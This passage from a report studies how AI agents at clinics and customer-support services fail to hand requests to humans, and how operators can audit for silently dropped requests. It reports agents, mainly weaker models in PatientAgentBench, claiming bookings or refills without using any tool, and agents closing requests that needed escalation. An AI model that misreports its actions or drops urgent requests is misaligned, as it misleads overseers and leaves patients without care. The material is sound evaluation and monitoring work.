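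This safety came almost entirely from the models not answering. When the number was withheld, the open models said they couldn't determine the answer in 95.8% of the faulty runs, and the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. On six new types of fault, some of which the check can't detect, 24.5% of answers were still wrong. If an agent tells a patient that it can't determine whether a doctor is available and then ends the call, the request is still lost. Agents need to forward a request to a person whenever they can't determine the answer.

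The experiments tested searches, whereas forwarding a request usually creates a new record. Dip and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a corresponding check for new records, which is to read the record back after writing it. For a message to a doctor, the agent's software would look in the doctor's own task list and treat the message as unsent if it isn't there.

### Escalation in PatientAgentBench

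*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to simulating the work of a clinic's agent. The researchers work for Amazon, which sells agents to clinics. A language model plays a patient with a medical record, a reason for getting in touch and a personality, such as anxious, terse or confused. The agent can see the record but not the reason, so it has to find out what is wrong. It has 15 tools, including ones for booking appointments, messaging the patient's doctor and joining a queue for a video call.

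Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then read the whole conversation and the tool results and score it from 1 to 5 on six scales. An average of 3 is a pass. Two of the scales cover escalation:

- Under clinical safety, an agent automatically gets a 1 if it misses an obvious emergency, gives no crisis line to a suicidal patient, or claims to have messaged a doctor without using the tool.
- Under triage quality, it normally has to ask at least one relevant question before it recommends a level of care. In a clear emergency, it should escalate at once.

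Ten models each handled the same 1,200 scenarios. The table shows the pass rates of four.

| Model | Task completion | Clinical safety | Triage quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 94% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93% | 56% | 32% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did what patients asked in nearly every conversation, but its triage was rated a pass in barely a third. Even weak models reliably escalated clear emergencies. They had more trouble with routine requests from people with complicated illnesses. For example, when someone whose symptoms were getting worse asked for a refill, the agent often just processed it. Triage scores were also lower when the simulated patient was terse, stoic or skeptical.

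False claims of completed actions came mainly from the weakest models, and Qwen3-Next-80B often reported bookings or refills without having used any tool. This differs somewhat from Advani's results, in which strong models made such claims too, but the two studies used different models, tasks and methods. PatientAgentBench relies on AI judges to detect false claims, which Advani's judges did poorly. PatientAgentBench's judges are newer and are explicitly told to look for tool calls, so they may be much better, but nobody checked their verdicts against the final database.

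Eight clinicians scored a sample of 75 conversations. Their average score was within one point of the judges' score in 84% of cases for triage and 79% for clinical safety. This standard is loose because it counts a 2 and a 3 as agreement, even though only one of them is a pass. The judges were stricter than the clinicians by about half a point on triage and almost a full point on safety, so clinicians would probably have passed more conversations.

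The scoring also gives full credit for some responses that leave a clinic uninformed. For example, telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance can count as both correct triage and a completed task, even if no one at the practice hears about it.

In a further experiment, Vatanparvar and colleagues added screening and safety rules to the agent's instructions without changing the underlying model. Pass rates rose to nearly 99% on every scale. This is encouraging for operators, who can change an agent's instructions far more easily than its model. But the researchers based the instructions on the test's own results, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

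### SCOPE's rule for repeated requests

Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, test how well a monitoring system can read a customer support conversation and decide whether the agent's last reply followed an escalation rule. The rule is that an agent should escalate once the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times, even in different words. The test uses 371 conversations and does not measure how often agents escalate.

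A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, was right 56% of the time when given only the rule and the conversation. Mazza and Levi's method, also called SCOPE, breaks the rule into small questions for the model, such as whether a message repeats an earlier request, and uses ordinary code to do the counting. This raised accuracy to 82%. A rival method reached 86%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got 91% using SCOPE's questions. GPT-5.5 reached 89% without such help, so a strong model may not need it.

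These judges did far better than Advani's, probably in part because they had to count what a customer asked for, which is easier than detecting that something hadn't happened. Still, accuracy combines missed escalations with needless ones, and Mazza and Levi do not report the two separately.

The rule suits a billing dispute better than a medical call, because a message that adds new information doesn't count as a repeat. If someone writes that their chest hurts, then that the pain is spreading to their arm, and then that they feel sick, those messages don't count as the same request made three times.

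### How far the results carry over to live service

None of these studies compared an agent's simulated results with its performance for real customers, so readers can judge whether the results would apply to real customers only by how closely the simulations resemble real calls. Clinicians rated the realism of PatientAgentBench's conversations highly, at 4.78 out of 5, although some simulated patients used phrases like "crisis level symptoms" that few people would say.

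The simulated patients are more cooperative than real ones, however, because they are instructed not to end the conversation too early if the agent is at least partly helpful. They also type, so the agent never has to deal with an accent, a bad line or speech impaired by a stroke. The tests largely exclude the problem faced by the patient in South Yorkshire who hung up in tears. A test with recorded voices and callers who give up after a few failed attempts would better reflect her call.

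Simulated tests also simplify by assuming that each case has a known right answer. A database can show whether a refund was made, but the four doctors in Denver disagreed widely about which messages they would have wanted to hear about at once. In simulations of clinical calls, some of an agent's apparent errors may therefore reflect disagreement about the right answer.

Failure rates also depend on the mix of cases. Two-thirds of PatientAgentBench's scenarios involve several illnesses or many medicines, because the researchers wanted hard cases. The agents Dip and colleagues tested met a faulty database far more often than most agents would. An operator therefore can't estimate how many requests it loses by multiplying these failure rates by its own number of calls, and needs escalation rates measured in live service instead.

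Comparisons within a test are more reliable, since both versions of the agent face the same customers. If withholding a suspect number prevents nearly all wrong answers and a warning prevents few, withholding is likely to work better in a clinic too, even if the percentages change. Operators can make such comparisons themselves by running their own agent, with its actual instructions and a copy of their software, through scenarios based on calls that went wrong. They would need to repeat the comparisons whenever the supplier changes the model. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna come from the same company and generation, but a warning nearly solved the problem for one and did nothing for the other.

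## Evidence from AI agents at work with real customers and patients

Companies have started to publish data from agents in live service, often in papers written by their own employees. In live service, customers can leave at any point, and the employee who takes over a failed conversation may already be handling three others.

### Alibaba's customer service experiment

In August 2024, Alibaba tested an AI agent on Taobao, its main online marketplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 680,676 chats involving 647 customer service workers. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of them to use the agent for 17 days, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. The agent took on only standardized requests, often about payments. These requests made up 5.8% of all chats. Workers with the agent supervised its chats and answered the rest themselves.

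Workers could take over from the agent whenever they thought it necessary. Two programs also monitored each chat. One triggered an "emotional" escalation when it detected frustration in the customer's messages. The other triggered a "technical" escalation when a request went beyond what the agent could handle.

Wang and colleagues matched each of 11,069 chats that began with the agent to a similar chat that a worker without the agent had handled. The table shows how the agent's chats differed from these. A repeat contact means the customer got in touch again about the same issue within seven days.

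| How the agent's chat continued | Chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 4,879 | +21% | +0.4 points | −0.01 |
| Emotional escalation | 954 | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 3,874 | −48% | −0.6 points | −0.86 |

(The lengths differ from the published percentages because Wang and colleagues treated changes in the logarithm of the duration as percentages. They give a fall of 64.6% for chats with no escalation.)

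After a technical escalation, the chat took longer but ended about as well as if a worker had handled it from the start. After an emotional escalation, customers were clearly less satisfied and more likely to get in touch again. The drop in repeat contacts when workers stepped in on their own could be due to chance.

### Why late escalation repaired less

Emotional escalations tended to happen late in a chat, after several fruitless exchanges with the customer. Technical escalations and those that workers started came much earlier. Wang and colleagues also found that workers made less effort after emotional escalations. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about 10 after other escalations, and took the initiative in 44% of chats, compared with about 57%. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers saw these chats as hard to rescue and gave up on them.

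That may be part of the explanation, but one message fewer is a small difference. The workers' share of the exchanges was much lower (43%, compared with 60% to 65%), but mainly because the agent had already been talking for longer. Workers also seem to have been paid for these chats by number and not by quality, which gave them little reason to spend time on an upset customer. But this applied to all the agent's chats, so it can't explain why emotional escalations went worse than the others.

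Choosing the workers at random also doesn't make the chats fully comparable. An emotional escalation happens only once a customer is upset, whereas the matched chat started similarly but may have gone smoothly. Some of the upset customers would probably have been unhappy with a human too. Alibaba also didn't randomize when chats were escalated, so the experiment doesn't prove that stepping in earlier would have helped.

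It is better not to rely on a customer's anger to trigger a handover, because by then the agent has usually failed more than once. Counting failed attempts would trigger a handover sooner and also help customers who stay polite.

### The chats that never escalated

The agent finished 35% of its chats without a worker taking over. These chats account for roughly two-thirds of the fall in ratings, weighted by the number of chats. Repeat contacts did not rise, so Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to how the agent communicated.

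The data make a large rise in repeat contacts unlikely, since an increase of more than about one percentage point would fall outside the margin of error. But repeat contacts don't include customers who gave up. Only about one in six of these chats and their matches received a rating. Wang and colleagues don't report that anyone read the 3,874 chats to judge how many had needed a worker.

Workers who used the agent got slightly better ratings (by 0.09 points) on the chats they handled themselves, apparently because they switched between conversations less often. Ratings across all chats did not change significantly, so an operator that looked only at the overall result would miss the lower ratings in the agent's own chats.

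### Fewer escalation messages at Airbnb

Airbnb replaced the AI system behind its customer support assistant in 2026. In the old system, one language model decided what to do and wrote the reply. In the new one, a large model makes the decisions, including whether to escalate, and a smaller model writes the reply but can't start an escalation. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), who all work for Airbnb, explain in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* that a single model can tell a user that "an agent can help" without deciding to escalate, which can lead to the kind of false success seen in simulations.

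The company compared the two systems in an A/B test, which randomly assigned 1,328 users to the old system and 1,346 to the new one:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that sent a user to a human after the user asked | 5.60% | 3.08% |
| Responses that offered to connect the user to a human | 9.56% | 2.49% |
| Actual handoffs to a human | 8.56% | 8.20% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the new system wrote fewer messages about escalation but handed people over at about the same rate, which they treat as evidence against under-escalation. Their interpretation is plausible if the old system often made offers that users ignored. Users could also still ask for a human at any point.

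But the test was too small to show that the handoff rate hadn't changed. Zhao and colleagues give no margin of error for the rate. If it is a share of users, about 114 people reached a human under the old system and 110 under the new one. The true change could then be anything from a fall of 2.5 percentage points to a rise of 1.7. A fall of 2.5 points would mean nearly three in ten handoffs had disappeared.

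Even if the handoff rate is measured precisely and stays steady, requests could still be getting lost. Suppose the old system handed over 100 users, 80 of whom needed a human, and the new one also hands over 100, but only 60 of them need one. If the same number of users needed a human in both cases, 20 more of them now go without one. The old system may have missed some as well, so a steady rate suggests, at best, that the new system is no worse.

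Airbnb also ran past requests through both systems. On about 1,000 of these, the new system correctly decided whether to escalate 97.3% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the old one. This accuracy is more informative than the handoff rate because it depends on a judgment about whether each request should have been escalated. But most requests probably didn't need a human, so a system could have high overall accuracy and still miss many of those that did.

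Before the wider release, 28 reviewers assessed 1,173 conversations with the new system, and missed escalations were among the most common errors. Zhao and colleagues report these as a share of all errors, not of the conversations that needed a human. They also list the subjects on which the old system had offered a human and the new one did not. Problems with check-in or property access made up 12.9% of these cases. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that such problems can require escalation even when a help article exists.

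At Airbnb, separate safety models send some dangerous situations straight to a human. Zhao and colleagues say these situations are too rare for precise estimates of how many the models miss, so Airbnb monitors the models in operation instead.

A larger comparison followed, with about 139,000 sessions for each system. The share of sessions with an escalation fell by about 1.7 percentage points, equivalent to roughly 2,400 sessions. Zhao and colleagues don't give the rate of actual handoffs for this comparison, so only the small test supports the claim that handoffs held steady.

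### Safety data for a health-care phone agent

Hippocratic AI sells phone agents that call patients about test results, remind them of screenings and book appointments. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), written by the company's own staff, describes its system, Polaris. Polaris combines a main language model with more than thirty specialized ones, including one that decides when to escalate.

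Before using the agent with patients, the company had 6,527 US nurses and physicians test it in 306,965 interactions. The clinicians talked to the agent as a patient would and flagged anything that seemed unsafe. Nurses at the company reviewed the flagged concerns, and physicians settled the difficult ones. They counted an error when the agent gave incorrect medical advice, and graded it by the harm it might cause. In the final version, 99.58% of the advice was correct and 0.08% risked minor harm, with no errors that risked severe harm or death. (The abstract of an earlier paper on the test, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, gives 99.38% for the latest version it covers, and 6,234 clinicians.)

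The test is impressively large, and a clinician who plays a patient with chest pain will probably notice if the agent fails to respond properly. But Mukherjee and colleagues don't report how many of the test calls should have led to an escalation. If 1% should have, that would be about 3,070 calls. An agent that missed a tenth of these would make about 307 dangerous errors, but its overall score would fall by only 0.1 percentage points.

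The live data come from more than 10 million patient calls. Between June and August 2025, the share of calls that the agent escalated, either by transferring them immediately or by marking them for review within 24 hours, fell from 3.40% to 0.77%. Immediate transfers fell from 1.22% to 0.26%. Mukherjee and colleagues credit better follow-up questions, which they say reduced needless escalations while preserving safety. They report that the error rate for escalation decisions fell from 0.32% to 0.07%, and they classify all the remaining errors as harmless.

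An escalation rate can fall for good or bad reasons. The mix of calls may have changed between June and August, and a campaign to deliver normal mammogram results presumably produces few emergencies. A better test would run the same calls through both versions and have clinicians judge whether the calls that only the older version escalated needed to be passed on.

The error rate of 0.07% is also hard to interpret because Mukherjee and colleagues don't separate missed escalations from needless ones. Suppose the rate is a share of all calls. Out of 100,000 calls, the agent would then escalate 770 and make 70 errors about escalation. If all 770 escalations were necessary and all 70 errors were misses, the agent would have missed 70 of the 840 calls that needed a human, or about 8%. If all 70 errors were needless escalations, the reviewers would have found no misses.

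The company does look at calls that the agent didn't escalate. Automated raters, which are language models trained on clinicians' labels, score every call on qualities such as clarity, tone and compliance with policy. Staff also review transcripts, incident reports and escalation logs. But Mukherjee and colleagues don't describe clinicians checking a random sample of unescalated calls for missed escalations. They do describe a similar check for paperwork, in which human reviewers rechecked every form field in a random 2.5% of live calls and found that fewer than 0.2% of fields needed correcting. The same method would work for escalations, although the reviewers would need more clinical training.

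### Silent failures in one agent system

Some failures have nothing to do with the agent's judgment. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes such failures in a personal assistant that answers messages and sends daily summaries through WhatsApp and Discord. Wu, an independent researcher, built the system and uses it. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something went wrong while every automated indicator looked normal. They went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days.

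In one incident, the agent finished a task and wrote a note about it in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The agent had treated this as an ordinary file, but any text in it caused the software to instruct the model to answer with a short code if nothing needed attention. The software then deleted that code from outgoing messages, so for 13 hours every message the user sent got an empty reply.

The alarms could fail too. During a nine-hour outage, a filter for quiet hours blocked the alerts, another program logged a warning but didn't send it to anyone, and a restart script reported success without checking that the system was working. When Wu deliberately introduced a fault to test a new check, nothing happened. Wu then discovered that 67 of the system's 827 automated checks had been running no code for months, so they always passed.

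Wu later reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the automated checks could have caught them:

| Question | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Could the existing checks have fully caught it beforehand? | 0 of 15 |
| Could they have given a partial warning? | 2 of 15 |
| Was it a kind of problem nobody had thought to check for? | 12 of 15 |
| Do the checks added afterwards block at least half of such problems? | 13 of 15 (87%) |

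The 87% is Wu's assessment of the new checks, not a count of failures they stopped. It is still believable, since a check is much easier to write for a fault that has already happened. Incidents did recur when Wu fixed only the immediate bug. For example, two days after Wu added a missing line of code in one place, the same omission appeared in eight others, after an automated tool copied the mistake.

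A person reading the system's output found about 70% of the silent failures, for instance by noticing that the previous day's analysis had not arrived. The system's 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, found almost none. This contrast partly results from how Wu chose the incidents, because a failure that a test catches immediately isn't silent. Wu acknowledges this and adds that the record omits failures nobody has noticed yet. Wu and Claude, the AI model that helped build the system, classified the incidents without outside reviewers, and Claude drafted the paper. The incident reports are public, so others can check them.

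The 70% figure is unlikely to apply to a medical practice. Wu reads the agent's messages and can also repair the system. In a practice, the patient reads the messages and the staff see only what the agent forwards, so someone at the practice would also have to read the agent's conversations with patients.

### Measuring what the agent kept

To calculate how often an agent fails to pass on requests that need a human, a company has to find out how many of the unforwarded requests needed one. None of the four papers on Taobao, Airbnb, Polaris and Wu's assistant reports that number, so none gives the failure rate.

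Reviews of an agent's conversations sometimes don't check whether it should have passed the request to a human. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a customer support agent that handled between 84.4% and 87.8% of its work automatically over about four weeks, a measure similar to containment. Experts found a critical error in 0.7% of 722 conversation segments. They also assessed whether the agent's questions, advice and actions met customers' needs. They could have used the same conversations to assess whether a human should have taken over.

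Slingshot AI runs Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the company, had clinicians read 600 conversations picked at random from 20,000. The clinicians didn't know how the automated systems had rated the conversations. Six of the conversations mentioned suicide or self-harm, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six.

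Stamatis and colleagues calculate that such failures probably affect no more than 0.5% of all conversations. The failure rate among conversations that involved a risk is much less certain. With only six cases, Ash could be missing almost half of such conversations and still have got all six right by luck. In a separate search of the 20,000 conversations, an AI judge and clinicians found three in which a user had mentioned self-harm and Ash had given no crisis resources. In one of them, Ash had got the user to promise to contact another person. When Ash responds correctly, it gives the user a phone number but doesn't alert a professional, so the study can't show how many of these people reached one.

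An older study did measure how many patients an agent missed. Dora is an automated system that phones people after cataract surgery to ask about their symptoms. *Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant* compared its decisions with those of eye specialists for 225 patients at two UK hospitals in 2021 and 2022. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care*, Dora correctly identified 94% of the patients who needed further care and 86% of those who did not.

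That result is encouraging, but Dora's task was much narrower than answering a clinic's phone. It called patients after one type of operation and asked about a fixed set of symptoms, such as pain and flashing lights. *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* (2026) explains that in Dora's current use in the National Health Service, clinicians also receive a report to review. A patient who calls a clinic can raise any problem, and the agent may close the request without anyone reading it.

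Google's AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients about their symptoms, has faced a wider range of problems. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a physician watched each urgent-care conversation live and could notice if AMIE overlooked something. This is too expensive for everyday use, but a clinic could do it for the first few weeks. The study also found that about 7% of the patients who enrolled couldn't finish because of trouble with their devices, which transcripts alone might not have revealed.

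## How to find requests that were never forwarded

A clinic has to search for requests its AI agent silently dropped to know how many there are. No single method both checks all five steps, from understanding a request to acting on it, and measures how often requests go missing.

| Method | Steps it checks | Main cost | What it cannot find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbering requests and comparing counts | Sending, delivery | Setting up a program, then a few minutes a day | Requests the agent wrongly closed |
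| Timers that raise an alarm if nobody accepts a forwarded request | Delivery, the start of action | Responding to alarms | Wrongly closed requests, and ones that staff accept but never deal with |
| Reading a random sample of closed requests | Understanding (with audio), recognition | Professionals' time | Rare faults, and calls that left no record |
| Seeded test requests | All five | Some staff time | Situations that nobody scripted |
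| Checking what happened to callers later | All five, after the fact | Access to records | People who neither call back nor seek care elsewhere |
| Comparing two detectors | The steps both detectors cover | Confirming each suspected drop | Drops that neither detector could notice |

The examples below use an invented group of clinics whose agent closes 8,000 requests a week and forwards another 1,925.

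### Numbering every request

Newborn screening in England has a similar problem. Every baby should have a blood test for rare diseases, but if nobody takes the sample, no error appears at the laboratory. The NHS therefore runs a computer system that looks for missing samples. According to the *Newborn blood spot screening failsafe solution user guide*, the process starts when a midwife completes the birth notification, which automatically creates an NHS number for the baby. The number exists before anyone takes blood, so the system can find babies who have a number but no sample. An older guide from the NHS Newborn Blood Spot Screening Programme describes the check as a search for loops that were opened but not closed in time. For example, staff might list all babies born at least 17 days ago whose sample cards have not reached the laboratory.

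A clinic can do the same with phone calls. The phone system should issue the number when it connects the call, because an agent that fails to record a request would also fail to number it. Each later system stores the number, and a program compares the records every day:

| Stage on one day | Count | Missing since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the phone system connected | 2,000 | |
| Requests in the agent's log | 1,985 | 15 |
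| Of these, closed by the agent | 1,600 | |
| Of these, marked as forwarded | 385 | |
| Tasks in the clinic's own software | 379 | 6 |
| Tasks a member of staff has accepted | 371 | 8 |

The 15 calls without a log entry may have come from people who hung up at once, or the agent's software may have failed to start. The six requests marked as forwarded that never became tasks may not have gone through, and someone should phone those callers the same day. The last eight requests have arrived, but nobody has taken them on.

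The program has to match individual numbers as well as totals, because one duplicated task can hide one lost request in the totals. Matching can also fail. According to PHE Screening's *Changes to newborn blood spot failsafe reports* (2019), when the details on a baby's blood sample don't agree with the baby's record, staff have to match them by hand, which can cause delays.

This method doesn't show whether the agent was right to close the other 1,600 requests. It also misses a second request within the same call. If a caller orders a refill and mentions chest pain in passing, the refill can account for the number even though the chest pain is never forwarded.

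### Timers outside the agent

A task in the right list still needs someone to act on it. Before an Australian hospital introduced an electronic system for acknowledging radiology results, its emergency department had documented acknowledgement of only 70.6% of 1,654 reports on discharged patients, according to *Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results*. Doctors may have read some of the other 487 without recording it, but the hospital couldn't tell which.

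An acknowledgement timer starts when the phone system issues the number and stops only when a named staff member accepts the task or the agent records the request as closed. The clinic might allow ten minutes for an urgent request and four hours for one that needs a same-day answer. If the time runs out, an alarm goes to a second person.

The timer has to run in a separate program that reads the clinic's task list directly. If the agent ran it, a crash could stop both the request and the timer, or the agent could mistakenly mark the task as complete without having sent the message. The alarm also needs a separate way to reach a person, since a quiet-hours filter blocked the alerts in Wu's personal assistant.

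A case in *Newborn blood spot screening*, a collection of lessons from incidents, shows why a second check matters. Staff at one neonatal unit did not take a baby's blood sample because they were stabilising him. He moved to another unit on day 5, and staff there assumed that the first unit had taken it. The person who checked the second unit's list every weekday was on leave, and nobody was covering for them. On day 12, staff at the first unit saw that the baby's record was still on their screen and phoned the second unit, which took the sample the next day. The system now also alerts a regional quality team when a hospital appears to have overlooked a baby.

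The monitoring program can fail too. NHS England's *What to do if the newborn blood spot failsafe solution is unavailable* tells maternity staff to keep their own list of births and NHS numbers, and to use sources such as bed lists so they miss no one. A clinic could similarly download the phone company's call list and check it by hand.

The clinic's log should also distinguish between reasons for a missing answer. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a shared record of work between people and agents, in which participants can add entries but not delete them. An agent that decides a matter is beyond it must record this as a distinct event, so that nobody confuses it with silence or a timeout. The proposal comes from a company and is still a draft, but a clinic can record these decisions separately without adopting the rest of the protocol.

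Staff can accept a task and then forget it. *Factors influencing digital review of pathology test results in an inpatient setting* reports that estimates of how often hospitals fail to follow up on test results range from 1% to 22.9% of inpatient admissions, partly because researchers define follow-up differently. AI Evals FAQ's *How do I evaluate sessions with human handoffs?* (2025) recommends tracking each request until someone resolves it or the session ends. The record should include why the agent handed over, what information it passed on, how long the user waited and what the professional did. A separate timer can measure the time from acceptance to resolution.

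### Alarms for too little traffic

Timers work only for requests that have a number. If the phone company stops sending calls to the clinic, no timer starts, so nobody sees an overdue task. During the 911 outage, one company noticed the failure because it received far fewer location queries than it expected. A clinic can set an alarm that goes off when it receives far fewer calls than expected.

Suppose the agent forwards an average of 12 urgent requests between 8 and 10 a.m. on weekdays. If callers ring independently, the chance that it forwards three or fewer on a normal morning is about 0.2%. An alarm triggered by three or fewer would therefore go off falsely less than once a year, and a test call would show within minutes whether the agent was still forwarding requests.

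The same alarm would not go off if an agent lost one urgent request in ten, because the average would fall only from 12 to 10.8. It works best for detecting complete failures. The clinic also needs a separate alarm for each site and phone line, because a failure at one of them may not show in the total for the whole group, as happened with Optus's national figure.

### Reading a sample of what the agent closed

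To find mistakes of recognition, someone has to read requests that the agent closed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that this is unavoidable without further assumptions. If nurses review every forwarded request but none of the closed ones, they can't distinguish a week in which all 8,000 closed requests were harmless from one in which all 8,000 needed a human, because the forwarded requests could be identical in both weeks.

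Lawyers have a procedure for checking whether they have discarded relevant documents, and it can also be used to find requests that an agent never forwarded. In a US lawsuit, each side has to hand over relevant documents, and lawyers use search terms or software to discard most of the files, which may number in the millions. They call the discarded documents the *null set* and the share of them that is relevant the *elusion*. In an *elusion test*, they read a random sample of the null set to estimate the elusion.

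When the City of Rockford, Illinois, sued a drug maker, it wanted the company to run such a test by sampling its discarded documents. The company objected to the cost. In the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018), the judge found the sample reasonable and noted that the company had offered no evidence of the burden. The city proposed that the company hand over any relevant documents in the sample and that the two sides then discuss whether to change the search terms. A clinic should likewise help the patients it finds and also correct whatever made the agent overlook them.

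Suppose the clinic group picks 300 of its 8,000 closed requests at random, and professionals judge whether each one needed a human. If they find no drops, the true rate could still be above zero. The highest rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%,

or about 80 drops a week. The *rule of three* gives nearly the same answer without a calculator: when none of n cases shows a problem, the upper limit is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who haven't yet seen a particular complication.

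If the reviewers find three drops, the best estimate of the drop rate is 1%, which again means 80 drops a week. The 95% range is roughly 0.2% to 2.9%, or about 16 to 230 drops. One week's sample can therefore reveal a serious problem but can't distinguish a good agent from a mediocre one. Webber warns lawyers in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) that a small sample with no relevant documents can misleadingly suggest perfect results.

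Larger samples help, but they soon require a lot of reading. To rule out eight or more drops in one week's pile, the reviewers would have to read about 2,500 requests without finding any. They can instead combine several weeks. If they read 300 requests a week for ten weeks and found no drops, they could conclude that the average rate was at most about 0.1%, or eight drops a week, as long as neither the agent nor the mix of calls had changed much.

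Legal practice is a poor guide to sample size. A court decision that the law firm Sidley summarizes says that elusion samples typically contain between 1,000 and 2,400 documents, for a margin of error of 2%. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, point out that this margin is two percentage points of all the documents, which is useless if only 1% of them are relevant. They suggest reading 1,600 of the documents that the software excluded. If none is relevant, the rate is probably below 0.23%. (The rule of three would give 0.19%, because it allows a slightly larger chance of error.)

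### Comparing the drops with the requests that got through

A low drop rate in the closed pile doesn't prove that the agent is good. If only 1% of requests need a human, an agent that forwards nothing has a drop rate of 1%. Grossman and Cormack therefore compare the estimated number of relevant documents missed with the number found.

The clinic group can do this by adding 60 forwarded requests to the 300 closed ones. The reviewers shouldn't know which are which, because people judge differently when they know what someone else decided. Suppose they conclude that 47 of the 60 needed a human. That suggests that about 1,500 of the week's 1,925 forwarded requests did. With 80 drops, the agent's sensitivity is

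1,500 / (1,500 + 80) ≈ 95%.

If there were between 16 and 230 drops, it could be anywhere from 87% to 99%, and the range is even wider after allowing for the small sample of forwarded requests.

Reviewers should listen to some of the sampled recordings before they see the transcripts. If the transcription software turned "I can't feel my arm" into "I can't fill my form", the transcript would look harmless. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a company where three trainers watched and scored 2,611 recordings of an AI interviewer between late March and late August. In 73% of the critical failures, the sound and picture were out of sync, which a transcript would not show. The trainers scored about 120 recordings a week, so regular review on this scale is practical for a company.

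### Reading more from risky groups

Drops are probably more common among some callers than others. Suppose 1,000 of the 8,000 closed requests are in a risky group, which might include requests from people over 75, from callers who hung up early and from calls in which the agent had to repeat a question. If 4% of these requests and 0.2% of the others are drops, there are 54 drops in all. A reviewer who read a simple random sample of 300 requests would find about two of them. A reviewer who read 150 requests from the risky group and 150 from the rest would find about six, and the typical error of the estimate would be about a fifth smaller.

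The clinic has to weight the results, because it has read a much larger share of one group than of the other. For example:

| Group | Closed requests | Read | Drops found | Estimated drops in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1,000 | 150 | 6 | 6/150 × 1,000 = 40 |
| All others | 7,000 | 150 | 1 | 1/150 × 7,000 ≈ 47 |
| Total | 8,000 | 300 | 7 | 87 |

Without weighting, seven drops in 300 would give an estimate of 187 among the 8,000, more than twice the weighted estimate. The weighted estimate still depends heavily on the one drop in the larger group. If the reviewers had happened to pick a forwarded request instead of that one, the estimate would be 40.

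*Neyman allocation* makes the estimate most precise by setting each group's share of the sample in proportion to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. With drop rates of 4% and 0.2%, it would assign about 115 of the 300 readings to the risky group and 185 to the others. A clinic that cares more about finding patients than about the exact rate can reasonably read more from the risky group.

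Nobody knows the rates at the start, so the clinic needs a pilot. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) uses a pilot audit to decide which AI-labelled records people should check next. In one audit of 350 LinkedIn records, reviewers found 62 misses and 8 false positives, so the method assigned the next round of checks to the unflagged records. With an extra rule for location, the AI's errors were more balanced (28 misses and 12 false positives), so the method divided the next round between flagged and unflagged records.

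An AI system can also help pick out requests that look suspicious. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer service agent for food delivery whose conversations are inspected around the clock by another company's model. The system can inspect only some conversations closely, so it selects a mix of the most suspicious, borderline ones, and ones that look harmless or unusual. If it checked only the most suspicious, it would keep finding kinds of failure that were already known.

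The share of conversations that this process confirms as bad is a lower bound, because most conversations are never closely inspected. If a system closely inspected 200 of 8,000 conversations and confirmed 40 failures, the reported rate would be 0.5%, however many failures there were among the other 7,800. AI judges have also been poor at spotting false successes in simulations. A clinic can use such a system to find extra cases, but it should estimate the share of requests that were never forwarded from a random sample of requests.

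### When reviewers disagree or make mistakes

Two equally qualified legal reviewers label the same documents differently about 30% of the time, according to Grossman and Cormack. Doctors can disagree even more, as the four in Denver did over which messages were urgent. Disagreement between reviewers can change the estimate more than the choice of sample does. If a lenient nurse marks two of the 300 requests as drops and a strict one marks six, their estimates for the week are 53 and 160 drops.

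Reviewers agree more often when the question is narrower. Stamatis and colleagues had two psychologists decide whether conversations mentioned suicide or self-harm and whether the user had received crisis resources. The two agreed in 332 of 343 cases (97%), and a third decided the rest. A clinic could ask reviewers whether a request met one of its written rules for forwarding, instead of whether a human should have seen it. If reviewers still disagree about some requests, the clinic can report both the number that every reviewer marked and the number that at least one reviewer marked.

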